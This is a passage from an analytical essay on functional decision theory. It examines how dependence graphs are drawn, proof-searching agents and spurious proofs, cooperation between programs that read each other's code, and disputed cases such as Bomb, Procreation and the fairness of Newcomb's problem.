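### Choosing the agent's source code

Casper (2020), in *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, applies the same idea to programs, treating decision theory as the study of which source code an agent should run. He describes FDT as the result of using CDT to select the code before a Newcomb-like game begins. By his definition, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would survive a free choice of the agent's source code.

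This test could be run as an experiment (the design is mine). An experimenter tosses a coin for each of 1,000 artificial agents and installs a one-boxing program if it lands heads or a two-boxing program if it lands tails. The predictor then examines the agents. Suppose 500 agents get each program. If the predictor simulates them, about 495 of the one-boxers and 5 of the two-boxers will find the million. If it only checks which factory built the hardware, it will fill the box equally often for both groups, because the coin toss makes each agent's choice independent of its factory.

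This improves on the predictor's past record, which doesn't show whether the predictor reads the code or some earlier trait that influenced it. It also measures how strong the dependence is. Here box B is 98 percentage points more likely to be full for the one-boxers.

The two tests agree about the cases discussed so far:

| Event | Can a commitment or a choice of code change it? | Does FDT need an arrow? |
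|---|---|---|
| Prediction from a simulation of the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Threat in mechanical blackmail | Yes | Yes |
| Cancer in the smoking lesion | No | No |
| Termites in XOR blackmail | No | No |
| Prediction from a fixed trait | No | No, if two-boxing is acceptable there |
| Prediction from earlier choices | Only if it comes early enough | Unclear |
| Choice of a causally isolated twin | No | Yes |

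One could fix the last case by stipulating that whoever chooses an agent's source code chooses it everywhere the code runs, so that the distant twin would change as well. But the experimenter would first have to know which brains and machines run the same code, which is the question the test was meant to avoid.

In a long comment beneath Casper's post, one commenter objects to the whole approach, saying that an agent who follows a logical decision theory chooses what her fixed algorithm will output, not which algorithm to have. The commenter gives the example of a being called Alpha, who rewards only agents whose code picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Alpha punishes everyone else, including those who pick the same option for another reason. Someone who could choose her code would install the alphabetical kind, but an agent who already runs different code can't win the reward,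 whatever she outputs.

This objection is sound. The source-code test is about what a designer should build, and it agrees with FDT only when the payoffs depend on what agents choose, not how they choose it. Another commenter notes that people don't control their own source code, although FDT is supposed to apply to them too. Casper replies that people can adopt new habits.

### An agent that looks for proofs

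A more ambitious approach gives the agent a complete description of the world and lets it work out what depends on its choice. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the world and the agent as two computer programs, with the agent able to read both. A version of Newcomb's problem takes four lines:

```
def world():
    box_A = 1000
    box_B = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
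    return box_B if agent() == 1 else box_A + box_B
```

Here agent() returns 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both. The third line is the prediction and the fourth is the choice. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() returns *a*, then world() returns *u*", up to some maximum length, and then returns the action with the highest *u* it has found. In this case it

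1. supposes that agent() returns 1, so that box B holds $1,000,000 and the last line returns 1,000,000;
2. supposes that agent() returns 2, so that box B is empty and the last line returns 1,000;
3. compares the two figures and returns 1.

The agent finds out that the prediction depends on its choice by proving theorems. Nobody told it about this dependence, and the program has no input marked "the agent's action". *Controlling Constant Programs*, a 2010 essay on this kind of agent, remarks that a control problem with no stated link between action and outcome looks meaningless at first.

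Proof search can also find a disguised link between the agent and the prediction. In the discussion of his post, Slepnev considers a world that calls a second program, agent2(), to make the prediction. If the first agent can prove that the two programs return the same answer, it still takes one box. No measure of similarity is needed to decide that two algorithms match, at least when the agent can prove that they agree.

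Similar programs, written by the present author, give the other verdicts that FDT's authors want. In the smoking lesion, a separate routine determines the cancer and never calls agent(), so smoking is worth $1,000 more whatever that routine returns. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer makes the threat only if agent() returns "pay", so paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses nothing. In XOR blackmail, a separate routine decides whether there are termites. If there are, the agent loses $1,000,000 whatever it does. If there aren't, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing.

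The last result holds only if the agent reasons before it takes the letter into account. Suppose it adds "the letter has arrived" to its premises and can't read the termite routine. It can then prove that it loses $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays, as an EDT agent would. Such proofs reflect every logical link between action and outcome, much as conditioning reflects every correlation. To avoid paying, the agent has to choose a whole policy in advance, as in UDT.

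Someone also has to write the world program. If the third line called gene() instead of agent(), the agent would take both boxes. If the predictor is software, the programmer can copy it into the world program without making a judgment. But if the predictor is a person working from a page of notes, the programmer has to decide what the notes would have contained if the agent had chosen differently, which is the same question as whether to draw an arrow to the prediction.

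Even a complete program may not be enough. Abram Demski, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, concedes that theories like FDT fail in simple formal versions of the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before it chooses. Once it has proved what is in box B, it can prove that taking both boxes adds $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor has foreseen this and left box B empty.

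### The five-and-ten problem

The impossible suppositions discussed earlier cause another difficulty for the proof-searching agent. The agent returns only one action. If that action is 1, then "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns *u*" is true for every *u*, because its first half is false. Most of these statements are useless for making decisions, but the agent might find a proof of one of them.

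Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how this can happen in a very easy problem. An agent may take $5 or $10. For each option, it acts on the first proof it finds about the payoff. It might then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that I take the $5.
2. Then there is a proof that I don't take the $10.
3. Then there is also a proof that if I take the $10, I get $0, because anything follows from a false supposition.
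4. If I find that proof before the sensible one, I compare $5 with $0 and take the $5.

So the agent can prove that if there is a proof that it takes the $5, then it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, a system of arithmetic that proves "if there is a proof of S, then S" also proves S. There is therefore a proof that the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes it. The proof of "if I take the $10, I get $0" is valid but spurious, meaning that it doesn't reflect what the $10 option pays.

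The fourth step works only if the agent knows enough about its search order. Slepnev's original agent is harder to fool because it takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it could derive a contradiction from supposing that it takes some action, it could prove that the action has any payoff at all, and so would take it. The supposition would then be true, so arithmetic would be inconsistent.

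But a designer could build a vulnerable agent by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a world that performs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The sensible proof has to work through that calculation, but the spurious one doesn't need to, so it may be much shorter. An agent that first considers the actions likely to have short proofs could end up with the $5.

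The best-known repair is a rule Vladimir Nesov devised, called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether there is a proof that it won't take some action, and if there is, it takes that action at once. A sound system of arithmetic can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) uses the rule to prove that an agent takes one box. The agent has an idealized device that reports whether any given statement has a proof. One-boxing provably pays $1,000,000, so if there were also a proof that it pays $42, the two together would prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, which is a contradiction if the proof system is sound. So the only provable payoffs are the sensible ones.

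This is a success because Slepnev never had to define what separates a "serious" hypothetical from a "silly" one, which he admitted he couldn't do. Benson-Tilsen later proved that something very like the rule is unavoidable in his own model. The agent is guaranteed the best outcome only if, for every action, it first looks for a proof of the highest possible payoff, which has the same effect as playing chicken.

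He doesn't find the rule fully satisfactory. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite itself. The rule is also hard to extend to an agent that uses probabilities, which has to condition on actions it may know it won't take.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) add that a proof searcher can misjudge other programs. They have it name the best action for a program that always picks the option with the lowest of three payoffs. Since the program provably won't pick the middle option, there is also a proof that picking it would bring the highest payoff. If the searcher checks the middle option before the best one, it names the middle one.

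An agent facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time can't rely on proofs alone, but using probabilities creates another problem. In a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post, a reader imagines a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent's probability function assigns 99% to "if I take action 1, I get 1" and 99% to "if I take action 2, I get 5". The agent therefore takes action 2, which makes both statements true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Training the function to assign high probability only to true statements therefore wouldn't have prevented this choice.

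### Programs that read each other

Proof search has had its clearest success in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that read one another's source code before they choose. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so the opponent doesn't have to be an exact copy.

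When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if it can prove that the other does. Löb's theorem, which also explains the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem, guarantees that both find the proof, so they cooperate rather than defect. They don't need the same code or even the same system of logic. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. They built a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

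Both are "modal agents", programs that decide only by checking what they can prove about their opponents' behavior. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if they provably behave alike against everyone. A modal agent can derive what its opponent will do from the opponent's code, so it avoids much of the difficulty about sameness and doesn't have to classify the opponent as a twin, a near-copy or a stranger.

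The derivation requires perfectly reliable access to that code, and perhaps an intractably long computation. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) reduced the computation requirement by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed, but the need for perfectly reliable access remains. Barasz and colleagues say that people's ability to read one another is only very slightly analogous to their setup, and that applying it to governments or companies wouldn't be straightforward either. Research on such programs continues, and Filan's 2026 interview with Oesterheld covers whether programs that search for proofs are compatible with programs that simulate their opponents.

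FairBot isn't a decision theory, because it follows a fixed rule and never works out which of its possible outputs would be best. Barasz and colleagues also found no useful sense in which any modal agent is best, since for any two that behave differently, a third cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. They left open what happens with probabilities, with more than two players, and in games with several stable outcomes, such as the blackmail cases where each party responds to the other.

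### One player and a stated tree

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that UDT is optimal in single-player games by a clear standard, expected utility according to the agent's prior beliefs. His case doesn't rest on proofs. If the game comes with a stated tree, finding the best policy is an ordinary calculation. The tree lists the chance events, the player's choice points, and the payoffs. It also marks which choice points look the same to the player, who must make the same choice at each of them.

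Newcomb's problem fits this format if the player chooses twice, once inside the predictor's simulation and once in front of the boxes. (The trees for this problem and the smoking lesion are the present author's.) She can't tell the two points apart, so the same policy applies at both. If the predictor has a 1% chance of misreading the simulation, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. In the smoking lesion, a chance event determines whether she has the lesion before she chooses, and smoking adds $1,000 on every branch. The blackmail cases work like Newcomb's problem, and the best policy is to refuse.

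These verdicts require no impossible suppositions. But by putting a choice point inside the predictor, the modeller decided that the prediction would change with the player's policy. Another modeller could make the prediction a chance event with a fixed probability, and two-boxing would then be worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. The tree contains the same dependence judgment as the graph, and Demski claims only that UDT is optimal once the tree is given.

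MacAskill doubts that prior beliefs are a sensible standard even then. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by her prior, but that she should obviously take the hummus. Demski answers that a policy can respond to what she learns. "Take whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility by her prior than "take avocado whatever happens", so UDT recommends the hummus. I think this reply succeeds. UDT ignores her evidence only where responding to it would have made her worse off elsewhere in the decision tree, as in blackmail.

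The tree also helps to explain why Demski excludes both games with several players and uncertainty about logical facts. In a game with several players, the tree shows the other players' options but not how their choices would vary with the agent's policy. Under logical uncertainty, the agent may know every rule of the game and still be unable to calculate what her policy leads to. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Demski regards it as a substantial reply to the charge that an FDT agent's probabilities must be incoherent, but so far it has produced only a kind of conditional that is closer in spirit to EDT.

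He also suggests that a machine might learn some of the arrows from experience. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation's move change whenever its own does. It may find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers. Demski warns that a structure learned this way might be right only by accident.

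Suppose the robot tests its conclusion by tossing a coin to pick its moves. If the simulation receives the same toss, their moves always match and the robot draws an arrow. If the simulation receives its own toss, their moves match only half the time and the robot draws no arrow, even though the two programs are identical in both experiments.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't replaced the judgment. Kocurek offers a way to interpret impossible suppositions but doesn't derive any of the arrows in a dependence graph from it. Makhija's 2026 theorem about interventions in deterministic models applies only once someone has drawn the graph.

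*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay from August 2025 or later, tries to make use of the contradictions. Its author first points out that "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" could mean many things. Addition might work differently for that one pair of numbers, the digits might stand for other numbers, or everything to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16. FDT doesn't specify which of these an agent should imagine, and it is similarly unclear what she should imagine when she supposes that her function returns something else.

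The essay proposes letting the contradictions spread. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, 0 = 1 follows from supposing that it recommends two-boxing but not from supposing that it recommends one-boxing. So an agent who could identify and discard the "contaminated" suppositions would be left with the action that FDT recommends.

The essay proves no theorem, and its author thinks the idea probably won't work. One obstacle is that failing to find a contradiction doesn't show there isn't one. A more basic problem is that any output would pass the method's test. If Fiona's function returned two-boxing, one-boxing would be the contaminated supposition and she would discard it. The method could at best identify what her function already returns, but she needs to know what it should return.

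In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines EDT and CDT precisely using structural equation models, in which each variable is a function of the variables it depends on. He also proposes "personal decision theory", which tells an agent to maximize her own utility according to her subjective model of what would happen if she acted differently. To compare theories, he imagines making a whole population follow one of them, perhaps through education or policy, and measures how well its members do. He proves that personal decision theory does best under certain assumptions.

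This gives the comparison between theories a definite meaning, which Yudkowsky and Soares's talk of getting more utility often lacks. But the theory takes the agent's model as its starting point. If two people's models disagree about whether a prediction would change with their choice, both people could follow the theory and still choose differently, with one taking one box and the other taking both.

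## Are the verdicts built into the way the problems are described?

Modellers still judge dependence without a formal procedure, so one who already knows which answer she wants can draw the graph that gives it. Critics of FDT suspect that its verdicts come about this way. In each of Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, XOR blackmail and mechanical blackmail, the agent's choice depends on whether the graph includes one particular arrow. A modeller who is free to draw or omit each arrow can get any of 16 sets of answers from equation (4), and Yudkowsky and Soares defend one of them. FDT gains little support from matching their intuitions if it could have matched any others equally well.

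Some evidence supports the suspicion. Yudkowsky has argued from the verdicts to the structure of the problems, and Demski treats awkward cases as requirements that a future theory of dependence must meet. To fit the smoking lesion to their equation, Yudkowsky and Soares gave Fiona two possible sets of preferences that she couldn't tell apart. But Yudkowsky's argument for connecting two calculators that run the same multiplication started from the probabilities, which come out wrong without the connection, rather than from a verdict.

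Someone designing a theory may reasonably work backwards from a list of cases it has to get right, but she can't then count its success in those cases as evidence for the theory.

### Is the theory silent or wrong?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that FDT is a "promissory note". He thinks that without an account of dependence, nobody can tell what follows from FDT, even in the examples meant to motivate it. If he is right, the published verdicts come from the people who developed the theory rather than from the theory itself, though he isn't accusing them of cheating.

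He also argues that FDT gives a terrible answer in a case called Bomb, described below. To get that answer he needs an arrow from the agent's function to a simulation of her, yet elsewhere in the essay he denies that there is any fact about whether a simulation runs her algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog likewise argues both that FDT has no content and that it tells people to set themselves on fire. A critic can consistently offer these objections only as alternatives. Either nobody knows where the arrows go, or they go where FDT's proponents put them and some of the verdicts are bad. If the first objection is right, there are no grounds for saying that FDT recommends anything in Bomb.

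Demski replies that Bayesians already accept something similar, since they regard the probabilities that represent a problem as deeply indeterminate. Perhaps the arrows, too, are the agent's opinions rather than facts she has to discover. He admits that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. The reply also creates a serious problem for FDT, because if the arrows are a matter of opinion, an agent who leaves out the one to the prediction makes no mistake, and FDT tells her to take both boxes.

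### Trying out rules for the arrows

Bentham's Bulldog's objections to particular rules, described earlier, together form an argument by elimination. If the agent considers everything she would learn from her function's output, she refuses to smoke. If she considers only what she would learn about other algorithms, she refuses when an algorithm checks for the lesion. The remaining option is to measure how similar two algorithms are, but Bentham's Bulldog doubts that any such measure could be uniquely correct.

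The argument by elimination doesn't show that no rule could work, because it leaves out two rules discussed in the previous section. One asks what would change if somebody picked the agent's source code at random. The other has the agent search for proofs about a program that describes the world. The agent smokes under either rule even when an algorithm checks for the lesion, because that algorithm examines an artery and never runs her code. Both rules have trouble with other problems.

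It is more damaging as a description of how people choose among rules. Bentham's Bulldog rejects each rule because it gives the wrong answer about smoking, and FDT's defenders would reject it for the same reason. If they kept narrowing the rule until it gave the right answer in every familiar case, the resulting rule would agree with their verdicts whether or not it described anything real.

### Which problems are fair?

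Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behavior in the problem at hand.

Schwarz asks what "depends" means in this definition. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means the kind of dependence CDT recognizes, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT".

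The arrow to the prediction therefore makes the FDT agent take one box and also makes Newcomb's problem a fair test of her theory. A theorist who omits the arrow takes both boxes and also has grounds for dismissing the problem, in which two-boxers end up poorer, as unfair.

Soares had given a partial answer in the exchange that MIRI published in 2017. He agreed that some problems are unfair, such as one where a predictor pays $1,000,000 to anybody who follows FDT. Anyone can invent a matching problem that rewards CDT's followers, so such problems can't help us choose between theories. But he said that the payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend on how agents act, and that a decision theory's whole task is to determine which action is best.

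*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, develops this into an argument from symmetry. The paper allows only problems in which predictors perfectly simulate the agent's actions and have no other information about her decision theory, and in which she is fully informed about the situation, including which simulations she might be in. If we admit problems that break these rules, every problem that favors one theory has a counterpart that favors its rival, and the two cancel out.

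One such pair is "Newcomb's Revenge" and "Newcomb's Apology". In both, the agent can take $1,000. In the Revenge, she also gets $1,000,000 if a deceived simulation of her takes both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem. In the Apology, she gets it if the simulation takes only one box. The table adds the present author's mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills box B only for people who will take both boxes. All the predictors are perfect.

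| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Mirror image of Newcomb's problem | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Revenge and the Apology cancel out if they get equal weight, since each agent collects $1,002,000 in total. Newcomb's problem and its mirror image don't cancel out, because the FDT agent takes both boxes once the predictor rewards two-boxing. It collects $2,001,000 from that pair, while the CDT agent collects $1,002,000. This is a good answer to Bentham's Bulldog's complaint that Newcomb's problem is as unfair as a problem that pays people for their theory.

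It does not answer Schwarz, because the totals credit the agent with the contents of box B, and defenders of CDT deny that she deserves that credit. A commenter beneath the essay points out that Newcomb's problem is clearly unfair on another reasonable definition of fairness, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the option that is causally most useful to them.

The essay's rules also exclude the cases in which people disagree about arrows, such as those where the predictor relies on a rough model, a gene or somebody's nationality instead of a perfect simulation. The essay describes Newcomb's problem as a world with two instances of FDT that receive the same input and so must give the same output. Anyone given that description would draw the arrow, but Nozick told his readers only about a being with an excellent record of prediction.

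Critics can also be wrong about performance. Bentham's Bulldog says that followers of EDT do better in the smoking lesion because they are less likely to smoke and therefore healthier on average. This would be true only if the lesion also influenced which theory people follow. Suppose that half of a population has the lesion, that everyone enjoys smoking, and that a coin toss determines which theory each person learns. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, half of each group avoids cancer. The EDT group doesn't smoke and averages $500,000, while the FDT group smokes and averages $501,000.

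MacAskill calls it a weak argument to say that FDT does best in a class of problems that its authors can't define. Demski partly agrees, saying that the paper "dropped the ball" and should have defined fairness within a simple type of game. He suggests single-player games with a stated game tree, in which nobody can write down an unfair problem. But such a tree already contains the judgment of dependence.

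### What did the simulation in Bomb see?

FDT's critics choose their descriptions as well. In MacAskill's Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to see which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and put nothing there if it predicted she would take Left. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note telling her that it had predicted Right and so had put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

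MacAskill says that under FDT she should take Left, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and the box would have been empty. He thinks taking Left breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

By my calculation, FDT's preference for Left depends on how bad the agent considers burning to death. Returning "Left" gives her a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying that way, and returning "Right" costs her $100. So she returns "Left" if she considers this death less bad than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

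The story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that UDT's advice depends on this. The table compares two policies for an agent who sees a bomb, assuming that she always takes Left when it is empty.

| What the simulated agent sees | If her policy is to take Left despite a bomb | If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
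| Nothing in Left | She dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ | She pays $100 with probability 10⁻²⁴ |
| A bomb in Left | She dies with probability 10⁻²⁴ | She almost certainly pays $100 |

If the simulated agent sees that Left is empty, she takes it, so the predictor almost always leaves Left empty. A real agent who finds a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT tells her to take Right, as MacAskill would. UDT tells the real agent to take Left and burn only if the simulated agent sees a bomb.

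MacAskill needs the second row, and he could get it by adding a sentence to the story, so pointing out the missing detail doesn't answer his objection to FDT. The commenter even thinks this version counts against UDT as a theory for human beings. A person who cared only about herself might reason that nothing she chose would matter to her if she were the simulation, but that taking Left would kill her if she were real. UDT can't represent such a person's values, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another reader replies that even she would have wanted, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to take Left.

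Some defenders say that MacAskill misdescribes the agent's knowledge. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an essay from August 2025, she can't take Left in full knowledge that she will burn, because she can't know that she isn't the simulation. The essay compares her to someone who wakes up in one of two identical rooms, depending on a coin toss. A box in front of him holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. He should take the box, since it is worth $4,950 on average. It makes no sense to ask what he should do given that the coin landed tails, because he can't tell how it landed.

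A commenter on that essay changes the case so that the predictor carefully analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating her. The agent then has no particular reason to think that she might be a simulated copy, but it seems to the commenter that FDT still recommends Left. The objection is sound, because the defense relies on the simulation, a detail of MacAskill's story that FDT's verdict doesn't depend on.

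Another reader argues that the note changes the problem. Without notes there are two possible decision functions, one for each box. If the agent may find no note, a prediction of Left or a prediction of Right, there are 2³ = 8. Agents with two of these eight functions do the opposite of any prediction they read, so whenever they get a truthful note, the prediction is wrong. The predictor therefore can't always leave truthful notes and also be almost infallible about everybody. But MacAskill doesn't need a predictor who is right about everybody, and an agent who takes the same box whatever she reads causes no such conflict. The reader also shows that, under some assumptions about how often notes appear and how often they are true, an FDT agent should take Right after reading about a bomb. MacAskill made none of these assumptions, so the result shows that his case is incomplete, but not that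 he analysed it wrongly.

### Which theory did the father follow?

Schwarz's Procreation case, about the man who would rather be miserable with children than not exist, needs a stipulation about someone other than the agent. Schwarz stipulates that the man has reason to believe his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

His choice depends on how strongly he believes that his father followed FDT. Let *q* be his credence in this, and suppose he values not existing at 0, a miserable life with children at 90 and a childless life at 100. (The numbers are the present author's.) If he sets FDT's output to "have children", he gets 90. If he sets it to "have none", then with probability *q* his father had none either and he gets 0, and otherwise he gets 100. He therefore has children if *q* is above 10%, and would stay childless if he knew that his father followed CDT.

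Defenders of FDT have answered with a version of the problem in which father and son always follow the same theory. An FDT agent then lives miserably, but a CDT agent is never born, because his father, also a CDT agent, preferred to be childless. FDT wins this comparison by 90 to 0. In Schwarz's version, where both sons have FDT fathers, CDT wins by 100 to 90. Both descriptions are legitimate. Which is more relevant depends on whether sons in the population tend to share their fathers' decision theory, which the original story doesn't specify.

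A commenter on Schwarz's post raises a different problem. If the father faced exactly the same choice, his own father must have followed FDT too, and so on back without end. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant any of his cases to be deterministic. This can solve the problem if each man in the family gives a 20% probability to his father's having followed FDT, including the first FDT agent in the line, whose father in fact didn't. The men then all have the same evidence and all have children, but the line still has a beginning.

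Schwarz's objection still relies heavily on the word "exactly". In equation (4), the agent sets his function's output only for the inputs he actually has. If the father had different evidence about the grandfather, he had different inputs, and a modeller could leave the father's choice unchanged. By stipulating that the two choices were the same, Schwarz supplies the dependence his objection requires, much as Yudkowsky and Soares supply it for Newcomb's problem by putting a twin in the predictor's mind.

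### How do agents get into the problem?

Demski proposes a rule that would constrain both sides. He says nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. The construction determines how likely each situation is, and he judges agents by how well they do across all of it.

In Bomb, the construction includes everyone the predictor might examine, and nearly all of those who would take Left find it empty. Demski compares the agent who finds a bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is imperfect because the agent can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't take back her bet.

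Demski's rule also changes what counts as the same problem. Suppose a workman left the bomb in Left by accident, without predicting anything. The agent sees the same two boxes, and the options have the same effects. A CDT agent treats this case and MacAskill's as the same problem and takes Right in both, while an FDT agent takes Right in the workman's case and Left in MacAskill's. Someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs thinks the bomb's history is irrelevant once the agent can see the bomb, so Demski's rule isn't neutral between the theories.

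Some descriptions also include claims about what the agent will do, and these claims may be false of agents who follow another theory. In the exchange with MIRI, Soares discusses a version of the cosmic ray problem in which the agent knows that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her. An EDT agent can know this about herself, because the belief makes her take the $1. A CDT or FDT agent would take the $100 anyway, so the description would be false of her. Soares counts it in a theory's favor when its followers can't be put into a bad situation in this way.

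The rule is useful, but it gives Yudkowsky and Soares more work to do. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's record but not its method, so it lacks a construction. A simulation and a genetic test could both be right 99% of the time, but an FDT agent would choose differently in the two cases. The smoking lesion problem needs a population in which smoking correlates with the lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares admit is hard to arrange among agents who know their own desires.

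Even a complete construction may leave an arrow undecided, as it does when the predictor works from a page of notes about the agent.

### Is FDT a way of describing games?

In 2017, Soares's anonymous correspondent wrote that problems with very good predictors are ambiguous, and that FDT might be valuable as a method for stating them precisely. Game theorists could then find the right answer with their usual tools. On this view, people's decision theories aren't wrong, but they "are unable to correctly formalize problems in which there are high-performance predictors".

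This would turn the charge of circularity into a description of the theory's purpose. If FDT is a way of writing problems down, we should expect its verdicts to follow from how the problems are written.

Soares disagreed. He said that engineers can build accurate predictors, and that an algorithm that is being predicted does better if its reasoning respects the world's logical structure as well as its causal structure. He conceded that nobody yet knows how to do this in general, but he thought it was clear in many simple cases. His main example was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists insist that defecting is rational, but two FDT agents who know that they both follow FDT cooperate.

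The correspondent's view fits the way FDT's verdicts arise, since anyone who accepts the graph can do the rest with ordinary arithmetic. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement. In the earlier dilemma between twins, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If we describe it as one player making a single choice that takes effect in two places, cooperating is better by $999,000. If we describe it as two players who each choose separately, defecting is better by $1,000 whatever the other does. Game theorists think the second description is correct, not an ambiguous draft of the first.

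When the correspondent objected that no agent in Death in Damascus can respond in the best way to her own beliefs, Soares replied that the objection assumed CDT's notion of a best response. He said that how to set up the hypotheticals is "the very point under contention". This reply is fair, but it also applies to FDT, whose hypotheticals can't show that its description of the twins is the right one.

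Schwarz makes a similar point from the grammar of conditionals. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if the agent would get $1,000,000 if she took one box. If that is their view, he says, they should present FDT as a special case of CDT, because many versions of CDT also tell an agent to consider what would happen if she took a given action. The dispute would then be about which conditionals are true. Schwarz thinks that when the agent can see that box B is empty, the natural answer in English is that she would get an empty box if she took it. He adds that how well different agents do over time seems irrelevant to what an English sentence means.

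### Drawing the graph without the answer

A test of the present author's design could separate arrows that come from the description of a problem from arrows that come from the wanted answer. Several people who understand subjunctive dependence each receive a description of how everything in the problem works, but without the payoffs. They mark which variables depend on the agent's decision function. They don't need the payoffs for this, because the value of the prize in box B doesn't affect whether a prediction depends on that function. Without the payoffs, they can't work out which graph would give a convenient verdict.

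Most people would probably draw some of FDT's graphs the same way. If the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, almost anyone would draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction. Few people would draw one to termites that were in the house before the predictor wrote any letter. The blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay follows a stated rule, which a modeller can copy into the graph.

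The usual description of Newcomb's problem would be a worse basis for judging dependence, because it gives the predictor's record of success but no mechanism. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* quotes this version, adds that the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, and concludes that she must take one box "given the assumption of subjunctive dependence". The conclusion follows from that assumption, but a modeller couldn't have derived the assumption from the quoted description alone.

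FDT's supporters disagree about some graphs, even though they know the payoffs and mostly want the same verdicts. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, an editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats being Scottish as something an agent can't control. Demski suspects some other Scots might decide differently if the agent did. A third commenter thinks FDT might recommend taking one box after all if Scotland were known for following FDT.

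MacAskill presumed that an FDT agent would take one box if an onlooker had filled the box after inspecting a physical process that inclines people to one-box. The editor puts the process upstream of the decision, where setting the agent's function can't change it, and asks, "are we making different graphs?" The editor thinks all the difficulty is in turning the English description into a graph.

Readers also disagree about Parfit's hitchhiker, another standard case. A driver finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert and will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him once they arrive. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* says that an FDT agent pays and lives, because people constantly reveal what rules they follow. A commenter answers that an FDT agent wouldn't pay a human driver, who goes by things like facial expressions and isn't running anything close to her algorithm. They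 disagree about whether the driver's judgment of her depends on her decision function, though both have read the same story.

One reader of MacAskill's essay doubts that the smoking lesion problem can be modelled at all. This reader argues that words like "urge" and "disposition" belong to an informal description, and that a procedure with a disposition to smoke is some procedure other than FDT. On this view, asking what FDT would do if it had the lesion is nonsense once the question is made precise. That goes too far, since a lesion could affect which preferences an agent has without changing how she reasons from them. But the objection does mean that two careful modellers might put the lesion in different places in their models.

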